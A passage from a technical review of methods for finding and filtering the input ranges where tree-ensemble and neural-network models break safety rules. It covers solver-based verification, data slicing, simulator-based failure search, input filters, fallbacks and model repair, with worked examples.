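In 2026, Varshney and colleagues checked 800-tree models, which are well beyond the Hitachi limit, but they searched for only one counterexample in each check. Finding a full set of ranges can take a thousand such searches, so an hour per search would still be far too slow.

In a different approach, some of the Hitachi researchers reduced the model before checking it, which lets developers trade precision for computing time (Kuruma, Myojin and colleagues, 2022, *Formal Verification of AI Model Bahaviors Trained by XGBoost Machine-learning Method*). They tested this on US house prices as well. Developers can also plan for verification during training. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, restricts the structure of boosted ensembles so that a program can check robustness against certain attacks in polynomial time, avoiding the exponential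 worst case. However, checking robustness is a narrower task than finding every range that violates an arbitrary rule.

Matsunaga and Yoshimura's *Formal Verification and Summarization of Results for Tree Ensemble Models* (2024) is the closest successor to the Hitachi method. Their program lists all violations of a property, then summarises the regions where they occur. In tests on four datasets, it was more efficient than existing methods, and its summaries scored higher on quality measures.

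Mitsubishi Electric (2025) reports a speed-up of tens to hundreds of times and has built the algorithm into a browser-based tool. The tool shows what share of the checks pass and draws a risk map whose shading shows how often the model fails under each condition. Mitsubishi Electric names two obstacles for developers, computing time and not knowing which failures to deal with first, and the map addresses the second. It would also distinguish a range that is 11% acceptable from one that is 79% acceptable, which a plain list of limits does not.

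### Exact regions, meshes and cubes

Sato and colleagues considered three other ways to describe the failing inputs. The most precise uses the paths that an input takes through the trees. In the gap model, the input v = 105 and μ = 0.35 reaches the leaves for v ≥ 100 in Tree 1, μ ≥ 0.3 in Tree 2 and v < 110 in Tree 3. Every input that meets these conditions gets the same gap of 70 m. Combining these conditions with the rule's limit, μ ≤ 0.4, gives exactly the failing region after one search.

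A mesh divides the input space into small cells of equal size. Starting from the cell with the counterexample, the program tests the neighbouring cells, adds those with violations and then tests their neighbours in turn. A cube starts from the counterexample and grows one step in every direction at once, until the newly added shell contains no violation.

The table shows all four strategies applied to the original rule in the gap model. The last three use steps of 0.01, and the mesh starts at the lower corner of the domain.

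| Strategy | Solver calls | Speed (km/h) | Friction | Acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact path conditions | 2 | 100 to below 110 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0% |
| Mesh | 151 | 98.8 to 110.5 | 0.298 to 0.406 | 21% |
| Box, one side at a time | 30 | 99.8 to 110.2 | 0.296 to 0.404 | 11% |
| Cube | 9 | 97.2 to 112.8 | 0.296 to 0.404 | 41% |

The cube is the least precise because it must keep growing along the speed axis as long as growth along the friction axis still uncovers violations. The mesh does worse than the box here only because the failing region is a rectangle and the cells happen to line up badly with its edges. The mesh would follow an L-shaped region much more closely than the box would.

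The mesh requires many more checks as the number of features grows. If the failing region is already α cells wide in each of s dimensions, one more round takes 2s·α^(s−1) checks. For seven features and a width of ten cells, that is 14 million checks, compared with 14 for the box and one for the cube.

Path conditions are the best choice for the gap model, but Sato and colleagues reject them for larger models. Even if each of 100 trees has only two paths, there are 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations, and each search finds only one.

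As in Kumar's earthquake model, most of these combinations are impossible. If each tree has one test and the tests are spread as evenly as possible over seven features, only about 194 million boxes remain. The program would also need to run one search for each box that violates the property, and none for the others. If a tenth of the boxes violated it and each search took one second, the run would still take more than seven months.

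### Exact regions for fairness

Zhao and colleagues have since made a version of the exact approach work for moderately large models. Their program, BoxQTE, uses a solver to identify the leaf an input reaches in each tree, which determines the box the input lies in. It then requires at least one tree to use a different leaf and searches again.

Their fairness property compares two inputs, so the program looks for pairs of boxes with different predictions. It then calculates which part of the first box is close enough to the second to violate the property. After processing a pair, it skips any that could only yield parts of the same region.

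BoxQTE finished all 25 tests on models with 50 trees and a depth of 3, in 131 seconds on average. Zhao and colleagues compared it with a method they adapted from neural networks, which keeps splitting regions in two until they contain no violations. The three variants of that method finished only five, six and nine of the 25 tests within ten minutes. BoxQTE is hard to compare directly with the Hitachi method, because the models in these tests had half as many trees as the Hitachi model and BoxQTE ran up to 17 tasks in parallel. Zhao and colleagues warn that the effort grows steeply with the size of the ensemble.

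An unfinished BoxQTE run still gives firm limits on how much of the input space fails, unlike an interrupted Hitachi run. Suppose the program has examined 60% of the space and found violations in 5% of the whole space. The total is then between 5%, if the rest has no violations, and 45%, if all of the rest fails. The program examines large boxes first to narrow this interval quickly. In one test, the interval was 1.4 percentage points wide after 250 seconds, compared with 60.5 points without this ordering.

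Exact regions also make it easy to produce test cases. In a model for German credit data, 0.04% of the inputs violated a fairness rule about age. BoxQTE mapped the regions containing these inputs and drew almost a million violating inputs from them in 32 seconds, while the best of four conventional testing tools found 1,930 in an hour.

### Counting regions and leaving some unresolved

Naik and colleagues count sensitive regions without listing them. Their tool, XCount, splits the problem by the values of the features under test and handles each part separately. The parts can overlap, so XCount keeps a random sample of the regions found so far and removes duplicates to estimate the total.

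In their tests, Naik and colleagues set XCount to give an estimate within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%. It solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes each, while the best alternative solved 721. They used the counts to confirm that regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, makes the model less sensitive. But a tiny region adds as much to the count as a huge one, and the count doesn't give the regions' locations, which a filter needs.

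*Counterfactual Maps* (2026) describes a way to extract some of the exact regions when computation is limited. The program starts with large regions and tries to certify that the model predicts the same class throughout each one. If it can't, it splits the region at one of the ensemble's own thresholds. It prioritizes large regions and those with training data, and stops after certifying a set number. It lists the remaining regions as unresolved.

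Some rules forbid a class in part of the domain, such as Kumar's rule against predicting sliding where the groundwater is deep. For these rules, the regions in that part that are certified to have the forbidden class are exact violation ranges. A cautious filter could also block the unresolved regions there. It would then catch every violation despite the incomplete search, but would divert more acceptable inputs.

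### The same problem for neural networks

The preimage of a neural network's output is the set of inputs that produce it, so the preimage of a forbidden output is the failing region. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) introduces the task of counting all the inputs that violate a property, and gives an exact algorithm and a faster one that estimates the count with a confidence interval. Computing the exact region is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

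Most methods therefore approximate the region from the inside or the outside. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) does this with linear functions. Suppose a score of zero or more means the network fails. The program calculates one linear function that is never above the score and another that is never below it. The network certainly fails where the lower function is at least zero, and certainly doesn't where the upper function is negative. A filter that has to catch every failure must block all inputs except those where the upper function is negative. It may block some acceptable inputs as a result, just as the Hitachi ranges include some to be sure of including all the violating ones.

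*PREMAP* (2024) also calculates approximations of both kinds and describes them as sets of polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. The faces can be tilted, so polytopes may fit a network's slanted decision boundary better than a box does. But their limits are harder to read, since each one can depend on several features.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) again uses boxes, but with probabilistic guarantees instead of certain ones. The method labels random inputs with the network's output and trains decision trees on them. Every leaf that contains only failing samples becomes a candidate box. It then tests random inputs from each candidate and keeps the box only if all of them fail. By the same zero-failure bound as for the rainy recordings, 299 inputs are enough to show with 95% confidence that the network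 fails on at least 99% of the box's volume. A program can draw these inputs in moments, unlike the recordings.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) describes an earlier method that can also list unsafe regions. Marzari and colleagues criticise it for relying on a single tree, which often splits the region into a very large number of pieces and can exhaust the computer's memory. They use many trees instead and get fewer, larger boxes.

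These boxes have the opposite weakness to the Hitachi ranges. They cover only a chosen share of the failing region, so failing inputs outside them would still reach the network. But they contain few acceptable inputs, so a filter would rarely divert one needlessly.

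## Estimating failing ranges from test data

A solver finds every input for which a model breaks a written rule, but a model can satisfy all its rules and still give wrong outputs. At 95 km/h on wet asphalt with a friction of 0.35, the invented gap model keeps a gap of 50 m. None of the developers' minimum gaps applies, because they start at 100 km/h. Whether the gap is enough depends on how the vehicle ahead stops. A car that reacts within a second needs about 26 m if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as the car can, but about 128 m if that vehicle hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly.

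To find out how often 50 m is too short, engineers need either labelled data (records that include the correct answer or the outcome) or a simulator in which they can run the system and see what happens. They can't calculate this frequency from any formula about the trees.

### Scoring every slice

With labelled data, engineers can look for slices, which are groups of rows that share certain feature values or ranges. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a random forest that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its log loss, an error measure (lower is better), was 0.35 overall, 0.22 for women, and 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates.

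Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, present an exact method for finding the worst slices. The program first divides each numeric feature into bins. A slice fixes one bin for one or more features, and its score is:

score = α·(e_S / e − 1) − (1 − α)·(n / |S| − 1)

Here e_S is the average error in the slice, e the average error in all the data, |S| the number of rows in the slice and n the total number of rows. The first term raises the score of slices with many errors, the second lowers the score of small slices, and the weight α sets the balance between them. The whole dataset scores 0, and a slice must score above 0 to qualify. By default it must also contain at least 1% of the rows, and never fewer than 32.

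Suppose engineers have 10,000 recorded situations for the gap model, and in 500 of them (5%) the gap turned out to be too short. With α = 0.95, some of the slices score as follows:

| Slice | Rows | Errors | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 60 to 100 | 3,500 | 320 | 9.1% | 0.69 |
| Friction 0.3 to 0.5 | 1,600 | 236 | 14.8% | 1.59 |
| Speed 60 to 100, friction 0.3 to 0.5 | 600 | 180 | 30% | 3.97 |
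| Speed 100 to 130, friction 0.3 to 0.5 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Speed 100 to 130, friction 0.1 to 0.3 | 50 | 20 | 40% | too small |

The top-ranked slice is medium speed on a wet road, where no rule sets a minimum gap. Fast driving on very slippery roads has the highest error rate, but it doesn't qualify because it has only 50 rows. This is a problem for safety work, where rare conditions can be the most dangerous. If the engineers lowered the minimum size to 50 rows and raised α to 0.99, this slice would rank first, scoring 4.94 against 4.79.

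The number of slices grows exponentially with the number of features, so the program has to skip most of them. This is safe because adding a condition never adds rows or errors. For example, no subdivision of the 50-row slice can reach 100 rows, so the program skips them all.

The program can also rule out slices by their score. Any subdivision of the 200-row slice has at most 40 errors and, if it qualifies, at least 100 rows. Its score is therefore at most 1.70, which it would reach with all 40 errors in 100 rows. If the engineers want only the worst slice and the program has already found one that scores 3.97, it can skip these subdivisions.

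On census data with 32,561 rows and 14 features, the search never took more than 68 seconds. On three other datasets, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop the search at combinations of three or four features. In two of these datasets, they stopped because strong correlations kept even very specific slices large.

Slice Finder, an older program by Chung and colleagues, doesn't subdivide a slice after reporting it. With a threshold they used in their tests, it would report the slice with friction from 0.3 to 0.5 and never single out the medium speeds within it, where 180 of the slice's 236 errors occur. Sagadeeva and Boehm criticise this restriction because it can hide the worst slices.

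The edges of a slice are only as precise as the bins. Sagadeeva and Boehm used ten bins of equal width, which for the gap model would be 13 km/h each. The weakness between 60 and 100 km/h would then appear as up to four separate slices, together covering 52 to 104 km/h.

### False discoveries

A program that examines thousands of slices will find some that look bad only by chance. Chung and colleagues calculate that if each test has a 5% probability of a false alarm, eight tests have a 34% probability (1 − 0.95⁸) of producing at least one. Ten thousand tests of harmless slices would produce about 500 false alarms.

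The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. With 10,000 slices, each would need a p-value below 0.000005, so the correction would miss many real weaknesses. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices. Both require the number of tests in advance, which is a problem for a search that stops once it has found enough weak slices.

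Slice Finder therefore uses α-investing, which starts with a budget of permitted error, draws on it for each test and adds to it whenever the program reports a slice. With a budget of 5%, the expected number of false discoveries is at most 5% of the expected number of all discoveries. Slice Finder tests simple, large slices first and risks the whole remaining budget on each test, which works well only if the real weaknesses come early. It also requires a minimum effect size, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large dataset.

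Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely with their method, because it returns a short list of large slices that people then inspect. They are right for the gap data, where a slice of 100 rows needs an error rate above 31% to score more than zero. If the underlying error rate is 5%, a slice of that size will almost never exceed 31% by chance.

The argument is weaker when errors are rare. If the model failed in only 0.5% of all cases, four errors in a slice of 100 rows would be enough for a positive score. About 17 of every 10,000 harmless slices of this size would reach that score by chance. Engineers can guard against this by retesting the reported slices on fresh data. For four slices, the Bonferroni correction then requires only a p-value below 1.25%.

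### When the features are missing

Camera images have no columns for weather or clothing, so they can't be sliced by these attributes directly. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao et al., 2025) creates the columns automatically. The method uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label each image with predefined attributes of the kind an operational design domain contains, then runs SliceLine on the resulting table.

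Wrong labels can hide a weakness. Suppose a model fails on 60% of people with hats and 4% of people without, but only half the images that CLIP labels "hat" show one. The error rate in the labelled group is then 32%. Gannamaneni and colleagues have people check 60 images per attribute to estimate how often the labels are right, then use that estimate to calculate the true error rate. The calculation assumes that the model fails equally often on people with hats whether CLIP labels them correctly or not, and likewise for people without hats. This wasn't always true in their experiments.

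Gannamaneni and colleagues tested a correction for errors in CLIP's labels on a model that should recognise a person in each of 202,599 celebrity portraits. The model did so in 94.4% of them. With correct labels, the worst slice was women wearing hats, with an error rate of 69%. CLIP's labels gave an estimate of 38%, which the correction raised to 61%. For people with hats and no beards, the corrected estimate was 69%, above the true rate of 51%. The researchers argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it.

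The search can find only weaknesses that involve the chosen attributes. Clustering methods don't need attributes chosen in advance, but engineers then have to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. One such method, DOMINO, put 64% of the model's misses into its top group, which is too broad to act on.

Other recent work develops both approaches. *HiBug2* (2025) enumerates combinations of image tags up to a set depth and drops those with too few images. *CB-SLICE* (2026) clusters errors by named concepts, which makes the groups easier to interpret.

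### Generating failures and learning rules from them

All these methods depend on recorded cases. If engineers can run the system on demand, they can generate new cases, label each one as a pass or a failure, and learn rules that separate the two.

In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) estimated failing ranges for 16 requirements on six systems with numeric inputs, including an aircraft autopilot and a network router. One test of the router took about four and a half minutes, so they couldn't run every case. They trained seven kinds of fast substitute model and predicted each result with whichever was most accurate at the time. They ran the real system only when the prediction was too close to the pass/fail threshold. A rule-learning program then turned the labelled cases into if-then rules.

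On randomly generated tests, the rules were right 83% of the time on average. They identified 88% of the failures, and 72% of their failure predictions were correct. Rules learned from random search alone identified 83% of the failures, and 57% of their failure predictions were correct. Used as violation ranges, the better rules would miss about one failure in eight, whereas the solver-based ranges miss no violations of their written property.

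One rule predicts that the aircraft won't reach its target altitude if the pilot keeps the nose down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds. The aircraft's handbook requires the opposite for a climb, so this failure doesn't reveal a design fault. Jodat and colleagues call such failures spurious, and confirmed that 47 of 56 autopilot rules describe them. In SOTIF terms, these rules are candidates for operational limits. Jodat and colleagues suggest using the nose-down rule as a safeguard against pilot error.

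The most useful rule for the router limits the combined traffic in three high-priority classes to 75% of their total capacity. An engineer with more than 25 years of experience hadn't known about this limit. A box with separate limits for each class can't express the rule exactly, and the program found it only because the researchers had also tried sums of traffic across classes as features.

### Rules for images that trigger failures

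Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, start from real failures and use a simulator to explain them. Their method, SEDE, is for neural networks that process images from cameras inside a car, for example to detect a drowsy driver. It has four steps:

1. Group the real images on which the network fails, according to which parts of the network contributed most to the output.
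2. Use an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects simulator settings, to generate varied images that belong to the same group and also make the network fail.
3. Search for images that are as similar as possible but that the network handles correctly.
4. Learn rules about the simulator settings that separate the two sets.

A rule might be that the network fails when the driver's head is turned more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees. The varied images in step 2 help prevent rules based on irrelevant features. Without them, the search might produce only images of blue-eyed drivers, although eye colour makes no difference.

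Fahmy and colleagues tested the rules on 500 new simulated images per group. In 25 of 26 groups, the network was significantly less accurate inside the rule's limits than on random images. One head-pose network was right on 87% of random images but, depending on the group, on only 6.2% to 79.8% of images inside the limits. Blocking the range with 6.2% accuracy would stop mostly failures, but if the range with 79.8% accuracy were blocked, the network would have been right on about four in five of the rejected images.

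The method had to leave out five other groups. In one, the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator couldn't draw.

### Searching for a boundary that isn't sharp

Many detector errors do no harm. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) therefore look for combinations of driving scenario and detector output that make the whole car unsafe. In their experiment, a simulated car had to stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle in front.

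Each combination had 29 parameters. Even with only ten values per parameter, there would be 10²⁹ combinations, too many to simulate at about five minutes each. The same scenario could also be safe in one run and unsafe in the next, because the simulator moved pedestrians at random. Sharifi and colleagues therefore estimated the share of unsafe results among similar combinations and placed the boundary where that share reached 10%. These estimates are rough when there are few simulations nearby. If 2 of 20 are unsafe, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 30%.

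Their search develops scenarios and detector outputs as two separate populations and tests them together. After 1,300 simulations, it found an average of 57.5 clearly different points near the boundary, compared with 18.8 for a standard genetic algorithm and 0.5 for random search. When points had to be very close to the boundary, the genetic algorithm did better than their search, and at the strictest setting no method found any.

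The search varies the detector's outputs directly instead of using a particular detector. Its results therefore remain valid when developers retrain the detector, unlike violation ranges, which apply to one trained model.

These three studies date from 2022 and 2023. Hodge and colleagues (October 2026) have since added another way to propose scenarios, using a language model, but their system doesn't learn rules from the failures.

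### Three meanings of "exhaustive"

| Method | What it covers completely | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | every input in the domain, for one written rule | errors that break no rule |
| Slice finding | every slice of the chosen form that is large enough, in the available data | failures that are rare, unrecorded or spread across bins |
| Guided search | neither all inputs nor all slices | anything the search didn't reach or the simulator can't represent |

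Sagadeeva and Boehm's method is exact in that no other qualifying slice in the same data, up to the chosen depth, scores higher than those it lists. New data could change the list. A guided search offers no such guarantee, even for the simulator it runs on. Jodat and colleagues selected rules that had matched only failures. But even if 29 random tests from a range all fail, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence only that at least 90% of the range fails.

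Guided search is still the closest to the SOTIF search for triggering conditions, because engineers observe how the system reacts in scenarios they haven't listed in advance. Fahmy and colleagues present their rules as input for the analysis in Clause 7. But their tests show only that the network fails, so the conditions they find remain potential triggering conditions. Sharifi and colleagues test the whole car, which is closer to the standard's definition of a triggering condition, but they produce points near a boundary instead of readable conditions.

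Slice finding has more in common with the Bayesian-network study of lidar data, which also looked for conditions in existing recordings. For many tabular models, it is the only one of the two data-based methods available, because engineers can't simulate the true outcome, such as the price a house would have sold for, the way they can simulate a car's braking.

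## Enforcing the ranges with an input filter

Sato and colleagues extracted their violation ranges so that developers could build an input filter from them. The filter runs before the model and handles each row in three steps:

1. Compare every feature with the lower and upper limits of the domain that the solver searched. If any feature lies outside, send the row to the fallback.
2. Compare the row with each violation range. If all its features lie within the limits of any one range, send the row to the fallback.
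3. Send every other row to the model.

With s features and k ranges, the domain check takes at most 2s comparisons and the range check takes at most 2ks. The gap model has two features and one failing region, so its filter needs at most eight comparisons. The filter sends the input for a car at 105 km/h on a road with a friction of 0.35 to the fallback. It does the same for a car at 140 km/h, because the domain ends at 130 km/h.

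The house-price model has seven features, and its two broken rules produced seven ranges. Checking a row therefore takes at most 14 comparisons for the domain and 98 for the ranges. Most rows need far fewer, since the program can move to the next range as soon as one feature lies outside the current one. All five ranges for the living-room rule start at a living-room size of 6,977 or more, so a house with a size of 2,000 needs only one comparison for each. Splitting the original range into these five raised the maximum from 14 comparisons to 70 but removed about a quarter of the blocked volume, which seems a good trade.

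### What the guarantee depends on

A finished search proves a statement about every row x, where D is the domain and R₁ to Rₖ are the ranges:

(x in D) ∧ (x in none of R₁, …, Rₖ) ⇒ the model's output for x obeys the rule

The filter passes only rows that meet the rule's left-hand side. If the search finished, the formula matched the deployed model, and nobody has retrained the model since, no output that breaks the rule reaches the rest of the system. The filter prevents harm only if the rule also captures the hazard and the fallback is safe.

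Rules often cover only part of a hazard. Kumar's rule A forbids predicting sliding where the groundwater is deeper than 5 m. Earlier research had found that liquefaction, in which shaken wet soil behaves like a liquid, has negligible effects at the surface once the groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 m. Kumar chose 5 m to be cautious, so a filter for rule A would pass a doubtful prediction of sliding at 4.5 m. Rules A, C and D forbid only predictions of sliding, so a filter for them reduces false alarms but does not catch sites where the model wrongly predicts no sliding.

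In a complete vehicle, a wrong output may also do no harm. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a car that stops because it mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian. A violation range has sharp cutoffs because the rule that defines it does, even if the danger grows gradually.

The domain check matters because the proof covers only inputs inside the domain. A filter that uses only the violation ranges, like the one Sato and colleagues describe, would pass a house with a living room of 14,000, which is outside the domain the solver searched. Few rows may need to be diverted. Kumar's domain, for example, excludes only two of the 7,291 sites.

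Developers could search a wider domain instead, but the proof might mean little, because a tree ensemble's output stays constant beyond its last threshold. On a road with a friction of 0.35, the gap model would keep the same 85 m at 180 km/h as at 115 km/h. That distance satisfies the 80 m rule, but the developers wrote the rule for speeds up to 130 km/h.

If the search stopped early, a filter can still block the failures it found, but the developers can't claim that it blocks them all.

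Missing values can make the deployed model behave differently from the formula. XGBoost accepts rows with missing features and sends them down a default branch wherever a tree tests one of those features. Kumar's formula has no such branch, so the proof doesn't cover a site without a groundwater reading.

The filter may not catch such a row either. Many programs represent a missing number as NaN ("not a number"), and checking whether NaN is above or below a limit always gives "false". If the gap model's filter diverts rows whose friction is below 0.1 or above 1.0, it will therefore pass a row with no friction value. A filter that passes only rows whose friction is at least 0.1 and at most 1.0 will divert that row.

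The filter should also round each feature as the model does and include both limits of every range. One house-price range runs from 6,977 up to but not including 7,110. Including 7,110 may divert a few extra houses, but it can't let a violation through.

After any retraining, the old ranges no longer apply. Developers can store a fingerprint of the model file with the ranges and have the filter divert every row if the file changes. They then have to search for new ranges, which may take much longer than the previous search. Kumar's solver found a violation of rule C in the unconstrained XGBoost model within a second, but it took 1,331 seconds for the unconstrained EBM. At that speed, the 822 solver calls for the living-room rule would take almost 13 days.

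Finally, the fallback has to be safe. Sato and colleagues leave its design open and mention simply rejecting the input as one possibility. Rejection may be fine for a house price, which a human valuer can supply later. But in the two-tree braking model from the first section, the worst failure is not braking at 90 km/h with an object less than 20 m ahead, and the car still won't brake if the fallback merely rejects the row.

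A fallback that is too cautious can also break a different rule. Suppose the gap model's fallback returns 100 m throughout the failing region. On a road with a friction of 0.35, the gap would be 100 m at 105 km/h and drop to 85 m at 110 km/h, which breaks the rule that driving faster must never shorten the gap. Any fallback value from 80 to 85 m would satisfy both rules. Developers therefore have to check the model, filter and fallback together.

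### Blocked volume and blocked cases

The share of the domain that a range fills can differ widely from the share of real cases it blocks. In the house-price study, the five ranges for the living-room rule fill at least 7% of the domain, because Sato and colleagues' program cut only boxes that filled at least 10% of it, and cutting removed about a quarter of a box.

All five extend from 0 to 33 bedrooms, however, so about 70% of their volume covers houses with more than ten bedrooms. The filter would probably divert far fewer than 7% of real houses.

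Kumar's data allow a direct comparison. Rule C applies to sites more than 2.5 km from a free face where the shaking is below 0.35 g. In the domain, distances run from 0 to 3.29 km and shaking from 0.33 to 0.57 g, so the rule's share of the volume is:

(0.79 / 3.29) · (0.02 / 0.24) ≈ 2.0%

Rule D adds the condition that the slope is below 0.1%, while slopes in the domain go up to 10.5%.

| Region | Share of input volume | Share of recorded sites |
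|---|---|---|
| Rule C | 2.0% | 0.055% (4 sites) |
| Rule D | 0.019% | 0.014% (1 site) |

For rule C, volume overstates the number of real cases by a factor of about 36. For rule D, the share of volume and the share of real cases are almost equal, because its extra condition divides the volume by 105 but reduces the number of sites only from four to one.

A small range can also block many real cases. With the coarse steps from the earlier example, the gap model's range starts at 92 km/h, although the 80 m rule applies only from 100 km/h. The box fills only 4% of the domain, but on a road with a 100 km/h limit, most cars might travel at 92 to 100 km/h. When the road is wet, the filter would divert nearly all of these cars, and almost every diversion would be a false rejection. Finer steps would be worth the extra solver calls here.

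Developers can run the filter over past records to measure the fallback's workload, which is the share of rows diverted. They can then run the model on those rows and check the rule to count the false rejections. If none of 10,000 independent rows falls within a range, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that the filter will divert fewer than 0.03% of similar rows. Diversions may still come in clusters, which matters if the fallback is a person. For example, one wet evening can put thousands of cars in the same range at once.

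There are no published measurements of this kind. Sato and colleagues extracted ranges but didn't test a filter that uses them. Kumar cites their proposal but responds to violations by retraining. There is no known example from 2025 or 2026 of a deployed or tested range filter for a tabular model, though companies may use such filters without reporting it.

### Checking the answer instead

If a rule concerns a single input and its output, developers can avoid most of these difficulties by running the model and checking its answer. For the gap model, the check would be:

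v ≥ 100 ∧ μ ≤ 0.4 ∧ f(v, μ) < 80 ⇒ use the fallback

The filter diverts every row that breaks the rule and no others. It needs no solver, so it doesn't depend on a search finishing or a formula matching the model. It also works after retraining. The fallback can be as simple as having the program replace 70 m with 80 m.

Sato and colleagues call output checks policing functions. They prefer the input filter because it acts before the model runs, which they say makes it more useful for systems that must handle failures quickly. They didn't time either method, but for tree ensembles the difference in speed is tiny. The house-price model has 100 trees with at most three tests on each path, so one prediction needs at most 300 comparisons and about 100 additions, which take an ordinary processor a few microseconds at most.

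The filter also saves time only on the rows it diverts. Every other row goes through both the filter and the model, so a filter that rarely diverts anything makes the system slower on average. A long list of ranges makes this worse, since checking 10,000 ranges over 20 features could take up to 400,000 comparisons per row, far more than the model needs. Speed is a better reason to use the filter when the model is a large neural network or an outside service that charges for each prediction.

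More importantly, developers have the ranges before deployment. With an output check alone, they learn where the model fails only from the cases they happen to run. If they have a complete list of ranges, they know everywhere the fallback might have to take over and can test the fallback throughout each range, including the edges. They can also tell users in advance which inputs the model can't handle.

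Known limits also give the system time to prepare. Suppose a car on a wet road accelerates from 95 km/h at 1 m/s². A program that has the limits can calculate that the car will reach the gap model's failing region in about 1.4 seconds, while an output check triggers only once the car is there. A driver who is reading would need more than 1.4 seconds of warning, but the car could stop accelerating until the driver is ready.

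Developers can get these benefits without letting the filter control the system if they use the ranges to design and test the fallback, then rely on an output check during operation. For rules about one input, this combination seems better than a filter alone because it causes no false rejections. Some systems may need both an input filter and an output check. Sharifi and colleagues describe safety monitors that check a component's inputs and outputs and can switch to a more trustworthy but less efficient component.

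### Rules that compare two inputs

Monotonicity is harder to enforce because it concerns a pair of inputs, and each output may look acceptable by itself. Suppose a different model keeps a gap of 70 m at speeds from 100 to below 110 km/h but only 65 m from 110 to 130 km/h. The solver would return a pair such as 105 and 115 km/h. The filter receives one row at a time, so developers have to choose which side of the pair to block.

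Blocking either speed range removes every violating pair from the model's outputs. If the developers block 110 to 130 km/h, the fallback has to keep a distance of at least 70 m in that range, which makes the car safer. Blocking 100 to 110 km/h diverts a smaller range, but the fallback may then keep at most 65 m, so the system would obey the rule by following more closely. Both options satisfy the formula, so the solver can't choose between them.

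When violations are widespread, a filter may have to divert too many inputs. Kumar increased the shaking step by step at 120 sample sites and recorded whether the predicted risk ever fell. For the XGBoost models without constraints, it fell at all 120 sites, so a filter for rule B would have to divert at least one level of shaking at each site.

Developers could correct the output instead. For each row, they would also run the model at every weaker level of shaking and use the highest score. This corrected score can never fall as the shaking increases. Trees change their output only at thresholds, so one run per interval between thresholds is enough. If each feature in Kumar's model has an equal share of the thresholds, this takes at most 571 runs per row. The correction can only raise scores, so it may produce more false alarms.

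### Changing the model itself

Developers can also try to repair the model so that it no longer needs a filter. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues do this by adjusting the leaf values of XGBoost models that choose actions in planning problems, such as stacking blocks or driving a truck along an icy road. They first collect faults, which are decisions that can lead from a safe situation to one where safety is no longer certain. An optimisation program then finds the smallest total change to the leaf values that makes the model choose a different action at each fault.

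The gap model shows why such a repair can have side effects. The failing region needs another 10 m, and the developers could add this to a leaf in any of the three trees:

| Leaf raised by 10 m | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Tree 1, speeds of 100 km/h and above | all gaps at these speeds grow by 10 m |
| Tree 2, friction of 0.3 and above | gaps grow by 10 m at every speed, even on dry roads |
| Tree 3, speeds below 110 km/h | on dry roads, the gap now drops from 80 to 70 m at 110 km/h |

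Each repair fixes the broken rule by changing one value by the same amount, so minimising the total change does not favour any of them. But the change to Tree 3 breaks monotonicity, which the original model satisfied.

Shared leaves can also be useful, because a repair may fix similar faults that nobody has found yet. In a logistics problem from Airbus, Cascioli and colleagues started with a model that could become unsafe from every starting situation. After the repair, a verifier proved the model safe, and the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 85% to 100%. The verifier proved safety in six of the 21 problems the researchers list, and often ran out of time or memory on the others. In one block-stacking problem, fixing 15 faults reduced the share of runs that reached the goal from 91.8% to 37.3%. The researchers report that the repaired models got stuck in loops.

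They also tried a method much like a filter inside the model. For each fault, they added a tree that heavily penalises the faulty action only in the exact situation where the fault occurs. In a larger version of the Airbus problem, they added 2,574 of these trees, and the model could still become unsafe from every starting situation. Repairing the leaf values for the same faults made it provably safe, though the optimisation took 45 hours.

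The penalty trees failed because each one covers only a single point. A violation range covers a whole box, so developers could build a penalty tree from the range instead. For the gap model, they could add a tree that outputs 10 m at speeds from 100 to below 110 km/h with friction from 0.3 to 0.4, and 0 everywhere else. This would make the model follow the rule without changing any other gap. On a road with a friction of 0.35, the gap would rise from 50 to 80 and then to 85 m as the car speeds up, so the model would remain monotonic.

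Retraining gives developers less control over what changes. Kumar's monotone constraints substantially reduced XGBoost's accuracy and fixed violations of only one of the four rules. None of the 33 model variants Kumar trained both satisfied all the rules and exceeded 80% accuracy.

By comparison, diverting the whole region of rule C would affect only four recorded sites. The ground didn't slide at any of them, so a fallback that always predicts "no sliding" would have been right each time. When a rule covers few cases and the answer is obvious, overriding the model takes much less work than retraining it.

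### Refusing uncertain or unfamiliar inputs

All the methods so far require a written rule. Developers without one can have the model refuse inputs it is likely to get wrong, or inputs that look very different from its training data. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls the first approach ambiguity rejection and the second novelty rejection. For ambiguity rejection, developers can either set the share of inputs the model must answer and minimise the error, or set a maximum error and maximise the number of answers.

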